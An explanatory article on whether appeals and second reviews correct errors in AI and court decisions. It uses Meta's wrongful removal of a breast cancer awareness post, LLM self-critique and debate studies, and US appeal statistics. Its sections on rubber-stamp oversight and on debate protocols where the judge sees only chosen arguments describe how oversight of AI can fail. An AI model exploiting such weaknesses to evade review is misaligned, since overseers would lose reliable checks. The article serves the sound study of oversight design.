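# Do Appeals and Second Reviews of AI Decisions Correct Errors or Confirm Them?

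## What is a second review, and where does AI oversight use one?

A second review is any later look at a decision or answer that can change it. The original decision or answer is the first verdict. For example, courts of appeal review trial judges' rulings, and senior examiners re-mark exam scripts. Some second reviews are appeals, requested by someone affected by the first verdict. Others are routine, such as when an examiner re-marks every tenth script whether or not a candidate has complained.

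Software now makes many first decisions, such as which posts to take down, how to rank job applicants and how to answer medical questions. Lawmakers and companies rely on second reviews to deal with its mistakes. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main privacy law, is typical. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that when an organisation lets a machine alone make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person has the right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the outcome. How much such a review can achieve depends on who carries it out and what information they have.

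### The removed photo

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign. Its eight photographs showed symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five included uncovered nipples. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories, identified the picture as nudity and took it down. Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), banned nudity but explicitly allowed it for breast cancer awareness, so the removal was wrong by the company's own standards. According to the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the automated systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top left of the image.

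The user appealed to Facebook, and the post stayed down. The company had already said that people would not review every appeal, and the published decision does not make clear whether anyone reviewed this one. The user then went to the Oversight Board, a body of outside members that Facebook set up to rule on disputes over its moderation. Once the Board had selected the case, Facebook called the removal an error and restored the post, but by then it was December and the campaign was over. The Board found that Facebook had learned of the mistake only because the Board brought it up.

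The same error has happened again since. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers fifteen posts that Meta removed in autumn 2024. Six of them used illustrations of symptoms and invited readers to check their own breasts. As before, Meta restored the posts after the Board raised them.

### Affirming, overturning and deferring

Most of the vocabulary for second reviews comes from courts. Reviewers affirm (or uphold) a first verdict when they leave it in place and overturn (or reverse) it when they change it. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Guide for Unrepresented Parties* (2022), "affirmed" means that the appeal court has concluded the earlier judgment is correct. Many affirmances don't justify that reading, because reviewers often defer to the first decision-maker.

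Deference is a rule or habit of leaving a first verdict alone unless it is clearly wrong. Under one common standard, "abuse of discretion", an appeal court may reverse a lower court that acted in an arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable way, as the Idaho Supreme Court's *Glossary of Legal Terms* explains. It may not reverse a ruling just because its judges would have decided differently. Review *de novo* ("anew") involves no deference. In *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), the US Supreme Court gave a practical reason for deferring on questions of fact. Trial judges spend their careers finding facts and become good at it, so an appeal court that repeated their work would probably add very little accuracy and use a huge amount of court resources.

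A rubber stamp is a review whose outcome hardly depends on whether the first verdict was right. Deferential reviews are different, though people sometimes call them rubber stamps too, because a reviewer who defers will still catch a glaring error. A moderator told to restore posts only in clear cases should have restored the Brazilian post, since the exception explicitly mentioned breast cancer awareness. It would have stayed down if the moderator clicked "confirm" on everything. Restoring every post on request is also rubber-stamping, which is one reason the share of verdicts that a review overturns can be misleading.

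### Five forms of second review

AI oversight uses second reviews in five main forms, and the removed photo could have gone through any of them.

The Brazilian user tried the most familiar kind of second review, an appeal against an automated decision. In the European Union, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms to offer a free complaints system for at least six months after a decision and to make it easy to submit a precise, substantiated complaint. If a complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Elsewhere, an appeal may not reach a person. The Oversight Board reports that it asked Meta to guarantee human review of appeals over nudity and that Meta declined. Meta replied that content reviewers already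 handle most appeals and that exceptions arise when capacity runs short. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to AI-first enforcement in which users can still appeal and people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

A person can also check an AI's decision when nobody has complained. If Facebook's classifier had sent the picture to a moderator before acting on it, the moderator would have seen the image and known that the classifier had flagged it as possible nudity. Meta has since improved its software's ability to find breast cancer context in the text on images, and it now sends human reviewers some posts that it would previously have removed, according to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* (2025). European Union law requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, under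 a rule set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

The remaining forms of review mostly use large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these programs on vast amounts of text to write by repeatedly picking a likely next word. An operator can use one as a moderator by giving it the rules, a post and an instruction to decide.

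A language model can review its own answer, which researchers call self-critique. Suppose a language model, rather than the older classifier, had removed the photo. The operator would give the model the picture and its verdict and ask it to look for mistakes. On the second pass, the model might notice the Portuguese words, particularly if the operator asked it to check for exceptions to the nudity rule. But because the same model would be looking at the same picture, a second pass would not help if it had been unable to read the text the first time.

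The reviewer can also be another model. Meta reported in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for "a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). The reviewing model's instructions matter a good deal. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), a study of panels of models that grade AI assistants' answers, makes one panel member a critic. The critic receives the earlier evaluations and instructions to find weaknesses, biases and gaps in their reasoning. A critic reviewing the photo would start from the verdict "nudity" and the reasons for it. A model that received only the picture and the rules would not see the first verdict, so it would have to form its own view without being swayed.

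Finally, several models can debate. In multi-agent debate, the models exchange answers over multiple rounds and then vote or converge. In judged debate, two models argue opposite sides and a judge decides. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) includes detailed instructions for debaters who dispute whether a model's response contains an error. Each debater must defend an assigned answer but should also adopt valid points from its opponent. The debaters can reason in private, and the judge sees only the arguments they choose to present. The instructions favour decisive tests and verified quotations and penalise repetition.

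Moderation has its own variant, in which one model acts as prosecutor, another as defender and a third as judge. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this arrangement improves decisions on ambiguous content, but it cites only one study. With the Brazilian post, the prosecutor would point to the five uncovered nipples and the general ban. The defender would have to look for an exception. This requirement is probably the format's main advantage, but it helps only if the defending model can read the caption.

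### What a second look can add

Any of these reviews can improve on the first verdict by bringing new evidence, an independent judgement, or more time or skill.

New evidence is the most straightforward. The classifier had no information about what the caption meant. A one-line complaint from the user ("this is for a breast cancer campaign") would have supplied it, and so would a program that transcribed and translated the text. Both the GDPR's right to give one's side and the Digital Services Act's provision for substantiated complaints allow for such evidence.

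An independent second judgement can help even when the second reviewer has no more knowledge or skill than the first, as long as the two make their mistakes on different cases. If one moderator tends to misread medical images and another tends to misread jokes, the second will often disagree when the first has misjudged a photo of symptoms, and the disagreement marks the photo for closer examination. Two moderators who both misread medical images will agree on the wrong decision. The AI Act relies on independence in one place, the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the European Commission's text allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

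People usually expect a higher authority to have more time or skill. A reviewer who reads Portuguese, knows the health exception and has several minutes is likely to judge the photo correctly from the picture alone. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes moderation as divided along these lines, with detection aiming to handle volume and miss as few violations as possible, while review and appeals call for precision and fairness. The survey also notes that human reviewers often face a heavy mental load because they receive so much flagged content and the policies keep changing. They may not actually have the extra time.

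A review that brings none of these things will most likely repeat the first verdict, though the result can differ by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may remove a post one day and keep an identical one the next. The new verdict may happen to be right, but the change isn't based on any new information about the post.

Such a review can still be worth holding for reasons other than catching the error. Facebook argued that restoring the photo left nothing to decide. The Oversight Board replied that the user was still owed a hearing and a full explanation, and that a ruling would also apply to identical posts in a similar context.

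### Two expectations

The best-known argument that a second review brings errors to light comes from the economics of law. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) notes that the losing party often knows something about whether the decision was mistaken. If people with a real grievance are more likely to appeal, the cases that reach the higher court will contain errors more often than cases in general. Concentrating on those cases may cost society less than making every trial more careful. The theory also explains why the losing party, rather than the higher court, can start an appeal. It fits the case of the photo well, because the user knew what the picture was for and had good reason to say so, while Facebook could hardly have examined each nudity removal by hand.

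Sceptics argue that the second reviewer shares the first one's information and incentives, and so will repeat the verdict and lend it authority. A moderator who sees the same image labelled "nudity" and has a long queue to clear has little reason to disagree. ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi, warns in its guidance on AI that reviewers who cannot interpret a system's output may simply accept it. Some economists add that the first decision-maker may take less care when someone else will check the work.

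The added authority can also do harm. A user who hears that a person has confirmed the removal may well give up. That person's involvement can also have legal consequences. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the British rules on automated decisions apply only where there is no meaningful human involvement. If any click by an employee counted as involvement, an organisation could avoid those rules by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the involvement must be active and more than a token gesture or "rubber stamp".

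The Brazilian post is evidence for both sides. The user, who knew the facts, appealed and eventually got it restored, much as Shavell's theory would predict. But the appeal to Facebook failed, and the company recognised its error only when an outside body, the Oversight Board, took up the case, although the picture included the words "Breast Cancer". In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues argue that independent oversight is necessary whether people or AI moderate. They co-chair the Oversight Board, so they have a stake in the answer. Facebook had asked the Board to judge the outcome and to treat as irrelevant whether a human moderator had ever reviewed the removal. That might satisfy a user whose post has been restored, but it doesn't help other users judge whether an appeal is worth making.

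## How can one tell a correction from a rubber stamp?

A review can introduce errors as well as correct them. The overturn rate counts both kinds of change together, so on its own it can't show whether a review did more good than harm, but simple arithmetic can separate the two kinds.

### Errors fixed and errors made

Suppose a share a of the first verdicts are right. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer puts right. The false-reversal rate, h, is the share of right verdicts that the reviewer makes wrong. After the review, the right verdicts consist of those that were right and survived, a(1 − h), and those that were wrong until the reviewer fixed them, (1 − a)c:

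accuracy after review = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

Suppose 900 of 1,000 first verdicts are right and 100 are wrong. A hasty reviewer who catches half of the errors but also overturns 5% of the right verdicts fixes 50 errors and makes 45 new ones, for a net gain of five. A careful reviewer who also catches half of the errors but overturns only 0.5% of the right verdicts fixes 50 and makes about five, for a net gain of about 45. The careful reviewer is much better, even though he overturns only 5.5% of all verdicts and the hasty one overturns 9.5%.

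The table adds two reviewers who have the same overturn rate as the hasty one.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-reversal rate | Errors fixed | Errors made | Overturn rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| Careful | 50% | 0.5% | 50 | 4.5 | 5.5% | 94.6% |
| Random | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 85.5 | 9.5% | 82.4% |
| Near-perfect | 95% | 0% | 95 | 0 | 9.5% | 99.5% |

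The reviewer who overturns verdicts at random raises the number of errors from 100 to 176, while the near-perfect reviewer, with the same overturn rate, cuts it from 100 to five.

The random reviewer is a rubber stamp because his catch rate equals his false-reversal rate. The same is true of a reviewer who affirms everything (both rates are zero) or overturns everything (both are 100%). A deferential reviewer is not a rubber stamp if she catches, say, 10% of the errors and overturns only 0.1% of the correct verdicts. If 100 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, she would overturn about 11, and ten of those would be real errors. A rubber stamp that overturned the same number would fix about one error and introduce about ten.

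The two rates also determine how much an affirmance should raise our confidence in a verdict. Before any review, each verdict has a 90% chance of being right. An affirmance from the careful reviewer raises that chance to about 95%, while one from the random reviewer leaves it at 90%.

When a case has more than two possible answers, as an arithmetic problem does, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another. This raises the overturn rate but doesn't change accuracy.

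### The break-even point

If a is the accuracy of first verdicts, c the share of wrong verdicts that a review corrects, and h the share of right verdicts that it spoils, the review gains (1 − a)c and loses ah. It therefore raises accuracy only if c/h is greater than a/(1 − a). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) both arrive at this rule for language models. The ratio a/(1 − a) is the number of right first verdicts for every wrong one. It is 3 when first verdicts are 75% accurate, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. As first verdicts improve, reviewers have to be more careful to do any good. At 95%, a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 right verdicts lowers accuracy even if she corrects every error.

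The hasty reviewer has a ratio of 10, just above the threshold of 9. If the first verdicts were 95% accurate, she would fix 25 errors and introduce about 48.

In an experiment by Reitich, one model's second review introduced more errors than it fixed. Llama 3.2, a small language model, solved 500 arithmetic problems and got 419 right. It then solved them again after reading a worked solution by another model, Mistral. It fixed 32 of its 81 errors but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 errors and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right answers, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. Part of this difference comes from the models' starting accuracy. Llama's catch rate of 40% and false-reversal rate of 27% lowered its accuracy from 84%, but the same rates would have raised Mistral's from 35% to about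 51%.

A useful baseline for any review is a model that simply tries again without seeing its first answer. If the model has a 70% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, it will go from right to wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3, and from wrong to right with probability 0.3 × 0.7. These probabilities are equal whatever the model's chance of solving the problem, so over a large set of problems the second attempt fixes about as many answers as it spoils. Accuracy doesn't change, and c/h is at break-even. A model that is right 90% of the time could get even a catch rate nine times its false-reversal rate by answering twice and keeping the second answer.

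Suspicious reviewers tend to overturn right verdicts as well as wrong ones, so making a reviewer more suspicious is not an easy fix. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found such a trade-off in language models. When researchers changed the instructions or examples in the prompt, models that got better at fixing wrong answers got worse at keeping right ones, and vice versa.

### Repeating the same review

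If one review helps, it's tempting to order another. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same two rates, goes over the verdicts again and again. Accuracy stops changing once each round makes as many errors as it fixes, which happens when

accuracy = c / (c + h)

For the hasty reviewer, this limit is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%, regardless of how accurate the first verdicts are. If every first verdict is wrong, three rounds of her review raise accuracy to 50%, 73% and 83%. If 95% of the first verdicts are right, the same three rounds lower accuracy to 93%, 92% and 91%. Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and the limit by 1 − c − h, which for her is 0.45. The careful reviewer's limit is 99%.

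Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit for language models that review their own answers. They measured the two rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions fitted the results of five actual rounds well, in tests with eight models and eight sets of questions. In a further test, they planted right and wrong answers so that one model, Llama3-8B, began at accuracies from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20 points. It ended at the same accuracy each time, even when all its starting answers were right.

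If the false-reversal rate is zero, the limit is 100% for any catch rate above zero. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by stopping the review of each question as soon as the model produced a right answer, which requires a checker who already knows which answers are right.

The formula assumes that the rounds are independent, so the chance of catching an error is the same in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. In practice, reviewers often miss the same errors again. Suppose 50 of the 100 errors are obvious and the reviewer can't see the other 50. She catches 50% in the first round, as before. The formula predicts that she will catch 25 of the remaining errors in the second round, but she will catch none because they are all errors she can't see.

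There is evidence that errors behave like this. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* tracked GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repeatedly repaired their own programs, and found that whether a program recovered depended overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich tested a chain of two different reviews, multiplying the rates from each step to predict the final accuracy on new problems. With a single set of rates for all problems, the prediction was about 12 percentage points too high for pairs of equations and 11 points too high for the most complicated arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced these prediction errors to about two and six points. The limit is therefore a fair guide when the cases are similar, but too optimistic when a few hard cases account for most of the errors.

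### Which verdicts reach the reviewer

Appeals cover only the decisions that someone contests, whereas the reviews discussed so far cover every decision. This selection can make the overturn rate even harder to interpret.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. If 10% of the people wrongly treated appeal, and 1% of the 950 rightly treated do, there are five appeals against wrong verdicts and nine or ten against correct ones. A perfect reviewer overturns the five and affirms the rest, so she overturns 34% of appeals. The system's error rate is still 5%, though a newspaper might report that it gets a third of its decisions wrong. The operator might say that appeals put mistakes right, but 45 of the 50 errors still stand, so this perfect reviewer's catch rate over all the verdicts is 10%.

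Now suppose the operator makes appealing much easier, so that half of the people wrongly treated and a fifth of those rightly treated appeal. The reviewer now fixes 25 errors instead of five, but she hears 215 appeals, so her overturn rate falls from 34% to 12%. The rate falls here only because more people are appealing, but a falling rate can also mean that the first verdicts have improved or that the reviewer has grown lax.

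One clear benefit of selection is that it lowers the break-even point. There are 19 right verdicts for every wrong one among all 1,000, but only about two among the original appeals. If the hasty reviewer reviewed all 1,000 verdicts, she would fix 25 errors and introduce about 48. If she hears only the appeals, she can expect to fix two or three errors and will probably introduce none.

### Shavell's case for letting the loser choose

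Shavell built his 1995 theory of appeals on this benefit. The theory requires wronged parties to appeal and others not to, and the two rates explain why they might behave this way. Suppose that winning an appeal is worth €1,000 and that the hasty reviewer hears it. Someone with a wrong verdict has a 50% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth €500 to him on average. Someone with a right verdict has a 5% chance, so it is worth €50. If an appeal costs €200, only the wronged party will bother. Any cost between €50 and €500 separates the two groups, and if the natural cost lies outside that range, the state can charge a fee or pay a subsidy. With a rubber stamp, the catch rate equals the false-reversal rate, so both parties have the same chance of winning and no fee can separate them.

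With the groups separated, appeals are worth having if the harm from leaving an error in place exceeds the cost of hearing the appeal plus the expected harm from errors the appeal court misses. Suppose an error does €5,000 of harm, an appeal costs society €1,000, and the court catches half of the errors. Each error then costs €3,500 on average with appeals (€1,000 + €2,500) and €5,000 without. Appeals also allow trial courts to be less accurate than they would otherwise need to be.

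The argument is weaker when losers can't tell whether the verdict was wrong. The Instagram user in Brazil knew what the picture was for, but a job applicant whom a program has ranked low may have no idea why. Price is also a poor filter for online appeals. European law requires platforms to handle complaints free of charge, so people who have broken the rules can appeal with little effort. The stakes are often so small that many wronged users won't take even the little time an appeal requires.

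Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, argued that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that come to trial as fixed, which understates what better trials could achieve and so overstates the value of appeals. His more serious objection was that if only wronged parties appeal, a judge who understands this will conclude that every appeal deserves to succeed and will reverse without reading the file. Once losers know this, they will all appeal, and an appeal will no longer indicate that the party was wronged.

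Shavell had anticipated the difficulty and proposed procedural rules forbidding judges to draw the inference. Schwartz answered that judges would still have a reason to draw it once an appeal was in front of them. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) took both criticisms to be about one assumption, that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial, and did not find them damaging. Courts do largely limit appeals to the trial record, which gives the assumption some support. A platform could go further by mixing appeals with randomly chosen cases, so that its reviewers wouldn't know which cases had been appealed.

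Appeals may also affect the first verdicts themselves. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, and that it costs little because they can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal and avoid them. In the formula, this raises *a* and leaves fewer errors to catch. A court whose verdicts are rarely reversed could therefore owe its good record to the threat of appeal, but its overturn rate would not show this. The threat works only if wrong verdicts are more likely to be reversed than right ones, so a rubber stamp gives adjudicators no reason to take care. A classifier is not motivated by its reputation, so any such effect on automated decisions has to come through the people who build and adjust the software.

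### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A second reviewer may be just as good as the first and still catch very little. Imagine two moderators who each get 10% of cases wrong, deciding only whether a post stays up or comes down. If their errors were unrelated, the second would be right on 90% of the cases that the first got wrong. Suppose instead that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always err together. The probability that both are wrong on a given case is

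0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.082

Out of 1,000 cases, the first moderator gets 100 wrong, and the second gets 82 of those 100 wrong too. The catch rate is only 18%, although the second moderator is right in nine out of ten cases overall.

Replacing the first verdict with the second doesn't improve accuracy here, whatever the correlation. The two moderators are equally accurate, so switching to the second's verdicts corrects as many cases as it spoils, 18 with correlated errors and 90 with unrelated ones. The second review helps if an expert settles the cases where the moderators disagree. With unrelated errors, they disagree on 180 cases, which include 90 of the first moderator's 100 errors. If the expert settled those cases correctly, accuracy would rise to 99%. With the correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only 36 cases, which include 18 of the errors, and the expert could raise accuracy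 to no more than 91.8%.

Agreement between the moderators also loses most of its value. When they agree, two moderators with unrelated errors are right 98.8% of the time, while the correlated pair is right 91.5% of the time, barely more often than one moderator alone. An observer might well take the correlated pair's low rate of disagreement as a sign of quality.

### Reviewing only refusals, or only approvals

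Many systems review only one kind of verdict. A rejected applicant can appeal, but nobody appeals against being accepted. A bank may require a second signature to grant a large loan but not to refuse one. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares how two such arrangements affect the mistakes an organisation makes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, as happens on a small scale when a system reviews only approvals. In a polyarchy, a project that one decision-maker has refused can still go ahead if another approves it, as happens when a system reviews only refusals.

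In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applications, 800 are good. Two officials each approve 90% of the good applications they review and 10% of the bad ones, and their errors are unrelated. The second official's decision is final for any application he reviews.

| Arrangement | Good applications refused | Bad applications approved | Total errors | Second reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
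| Review refusals only | 8 | 38 | 46 | 260 |
| Review approvals only | 152 | 2 | 154 | 740 |

Reviewing refusals gets good applications approved but also lets in some bad ones, while reviewing approvals keeps out nearly all of the bad applications but turns away many more good ones.

The break-even rule explains why the totals differ so much. In both arrangements, the officials catch 90% of wrong verdicts and reverse 10% of right ones, so c/h is 9. The refusals contain 180 right verdicts and 80 wrong ones, a ratio of about 2, which is well below 9, so reviewing them removes more errors than it adds. The approvals contain 720 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, a ratio of 36, so reviewing them adds more errors than it removes. If only 200 of the 1,000 applications were good, the totals would be reversed, and reviewing approvals would produce fewer errors. Someone licensing surgeons might still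 accept the higher total, refusing 152 good candidates to keep the number of bad ones approved down to two.

In content moderation, an approval leaves a post up and a refusal removes it. If only the person who posted can ask for a review, appeals will restore some wrongly removed posts and a few that were rightly removed, but they won't correct the software's mistake when it leaves a harmful post up. An operator that judged its moderation by appeals alone would therefore see only the wrongful removals.

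A committee can reduce both kinds of error together, but it requires more evaluations. If three such officials vote on every application, they refuse about 22 good ones and approve about six bad ones, for 28 errors in all. They carry out 3,000 evaluations, against 1,260 for one official plus a review of refusals. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of each evaluation. At some point, adding another member is no longer worth the cost. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) discusses an engineering theorem that a completely reliable system can be built from unreliable parts, and notes that this requires infinitely many parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost. And if the members tend to make the same mistakes, as the correlated moderators did,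 even a very large committee will keep making them.

### Measuring the catch rate and the false-reversal rate

To find c and h, an investigator needs both verdicts on each case and a way to know which were right. Total accuracy before and after the review isn't enough to calculate them. Reitich illustrates this with figures that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school maths problems right, and 183 after reviewing its own answers. It might have fixed none of its nine errors and made eight new ones, or fixed all nine and made 17. The catch rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%, and calculating it would require a record of each answer before and after the review.

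Unlike a maths problem, a removed post or a refused loan has no answer key, so somebody has to decide what the right verdict was, and it shouldn't be the reviewer. If the reviewer's verdict counts as correct, every reversal looks like a caught error, and the false-reversal rate is zero however bad the reviewer is. A panel of experts who have plenty of time and haven't seen the original verdict or the reviewer's would make a better standard. The panel needs to check affirmed verdicts as well as overturned ones, because the errors the reviewer missed are among the affirmed. Where reviews depend on appeals, it also needs a random sample of verdicts that nobody appealed, which contained 45 of the 50 errors in the selection example.

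The samples have to be fairly large. Out of 200 right verdicts, the hasty reviewer would wrongly overturn about ten and the careful one about one, and chance could easily hide a smaller difference. Wrong verdicts are scarcer, since 1,000 verdicts that are 95% accurate include only 50. Investigators can add wrong verdicts of their own, as Yang and colleagues did when they set their models' starting accuracy, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. For instance, when a model had made no mistakes on a question, the researchers cut one of its right answers short to produce a wrong one.

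The false-reversal rate can be measured separately, using only verdicts known to be right. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs that had already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them (8%), and 100 (28%) when it also received material from Mistral about the task. The false-reversal rate therefore depends on what the reviewer is given.

The catch rate and false-reversal rate can even depend on the order of the options. In another of Reitich's experiments, the model Qwen 2.5 chose among four answers to each of 200 maths problems, with the original answer listed first. Its estimated catch rate was 26% and its false-reversal rate 2%. When the same answers were shuffled, the rates rose to 35% and 8%. Qwen then kept the original answer 28% of the time when that answer was right and 27% when it was wrong, so its choice hardly depended on whether the original was correct.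 Overall accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 77%, partly because all four answers were the same on 91 of the problems.

Finally, the rates depend on the mix of cases. When Reitich used average rates from one set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy after review on a similar set, with Mistral reviewing Llama's solutions, the prediction was off by less than one percentage point. When the new set contained only one level of difficulty, the prediction was typically off by seven points, or about four with separate rates for each level. Appeals also differ in mix from ordinary cases, because people choose which verdicts to appeal. An operator that has tested its reviewers on a random sample of verdicts would need to test them again on appeals.

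## Why do appeal courts usually affirm, and do they catch the errors?

Appeal courts usually affirm, and they have kept count of their decisions for far longer than any online platform. In the year to September 2025, the federal courts of appeals in the United States decided 24,318 cases on the merits, rather than closing them for reasons such as a settlement or a missed deadline. They reversed 7.9% of them, according to federal judiciary statistics published by U.S. Courts. In civil cases between private parties, they reversed 11.5%.

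Reversal rates this low could mean that trial judges rarely make mistakes or that appeal judges rarely look for them. The statistics are also harder to interpret than they look.

### What counts as a reversal

The official reversal rate leaves out 2,608 of the 24,318 cases, most of which were requests made directly to the appeal courts. The 7.9% is therefore 1,711 reversals in 21,710 appeals. Among the rest, the courts affirmed 14,631 verdicts, dismissed 2,738 appeals, and in 2,226 cases ruled only on whether a prisoner could appeal at all. If we count only the verdicts that the courts affirmed or reversed, the reversal rate is 10.5%.

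A partial affirmance counts as an affirmance. If a jury orders a company to pay $10 million and the appeal court upholds the finding of fault but throws out most of the damages, the case is recorded as affirmed, even though the company may be very happy with the result.

The courts also use the labels differently. Each court of appeals covers a region called a circuit, and Huang (2011) notes in *Lightened Scrutiny* that some circuits say "reversed" where others say "remanded", which means sent back to the lower court. The Fifth Circuit reversed 15.2% of private civil cases and the Tenth reversed 7.0%, but the Tenth remanded as many cases as it reversed, while the Fifth remanded almost none. Including remands brings the rates to 15.7% and 14.0%, which removes most of the gap.

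A batch of unusual cases can also distort a reversal rate. The court of appeals for the District of Columbia reversed 153 of 176 criminal verdicts, or 87%. No other circuit reversed more than 17%, and this court produced 29% of the country's criminal reversals. President Trump's January 2025 pardons of people convicted in Washington over the attack on the Capitol are a likelier cause than worse trial judges. When a pardon arrives during an appeal, the court may set the conviction aside ("vacate" it) without finding any fault in the trial. Huang points out that the courts' data do not distinguish vacated verdicts from reversed ones. The data also don't include reasons, so the link to the pardons is an inference.

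Bankruptcy appeals distort the figures in the opposite direction. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, decided 417 of the country's 648 bankruptcy appeals and reversed one. These appeals look like a large group of related cases that failed together. The last column of the table leaves out these 417 cases, the D.C. criminal appeals and the rulings on whether prisoners could appeal.

| Type of appeal | Decided | Reversed | Reversal rate | Rate without the unusual cases |
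|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil | 5,602 | 647 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Civil, with the federal government as a party | 1,363 | 155 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Criminal | 6,962 | 521 | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Decisions of government agencies | 2,454 | 152 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Prisoners' petitions | 4,681 | 208 | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Bankruptcy | 648 | 28 | 4.3% | 11.7% |
| All | 21,710 | 1,711 | 7.9% | 8.2% |

The overall rate barely moves, but bankruptcy goes from the lowest rate to the highest, and criminal appeals drop to the bottom.

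The US Supreme Court, by contrast, usually reverses. In the term that began in October 2024 it reversed 47 lower-court decisions and affirmed 16, a reversal rate of about 75%, and its average since 2007 is 71%. The main difference is that the Supreme Court chooses its cases. It receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and hears about 80, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, and at least four of the nine justices must vote to take a case. Justices have little reason to take a case they think was decided correctly, unless lower courts disagree about the law. The 47 reversals are less than 1% of the number of petitions. The Oversight Board also chooses its cases, so its overturn rate should be read with the same caution.

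### Why most appeals fail

Guthrie and George (2005), in *The Futility of Appeal*, use the term "affirmance effect" for the courts of appeals' tendency to affirm, and look for possible explanations in economics, political science and psychology. The economic explanation is selection, or which losers choose to appeal. The political science explanations are the judges' own attitudes and the institutions they work in. The psychological explanations are status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias, a tendency to feel worse about harm caused by acting than about harm allowed by doing nothing. Lawyers would add deference to the lower court, which the rules often require.

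Howard Bashman, an appeals lawyer, favours a simpler account. In *What Are Your Chances of Winning on Appeal?* (2011), he writes that most trial judges do a good job and that some losers appeal because it costs them nothing, as when a criminal defendant has a court-appointed lawyer. A company facing a huge award may also appeal for a small chance of escaping it. If he is right, reversals should be rarer where appeals are free. Outside D.C., the courts did reverse only 5.4% of criminal verdicts, less than half the rate in private civil cases. Shavell's model predicts this too. The comparison is rough because most federal defendants plead guilty, which leaves an appeal court less to review.

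When plaintiffs and defendants fare differently on appeal, it is harder to separate the effect of which cases are appealed from the effect of judges' attitudes. In *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux*, Eisenberg and Heise (2015) found that defendants who appealed from state court trials won a reversal 40.9% of the time, and plaintiffs 21%. Perhaps appeal judges suspect that trial courts, and juries in particular, are too generous to plaintiffs, and so examine plaintiffs' victories more closely. Or perhaps defendants, who are often insurers or large firms with experience of litigation, appeal only when they have a strong case. Bashman's gamblers, who bring weak appeals against large awards, would lower defendants' reversal rate.

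Eisenberg and Heise found some support for both explanations. Appeal courts reversed 33.1% of jury verdicts but only 25% of judges' verdicts, as one would expect if appeal judges distrusted juries. But a jury trial also gives the trial judge more chances to make a legal mistake, for example when instructing the jurors, and that could explain the difference too. Plaintiffs' results at trial had little correlation with their results on appeal. If appeal judges were correcting for generous trial courts, one might expect plaintiffs to do worst on appeal where they had done best at trial.

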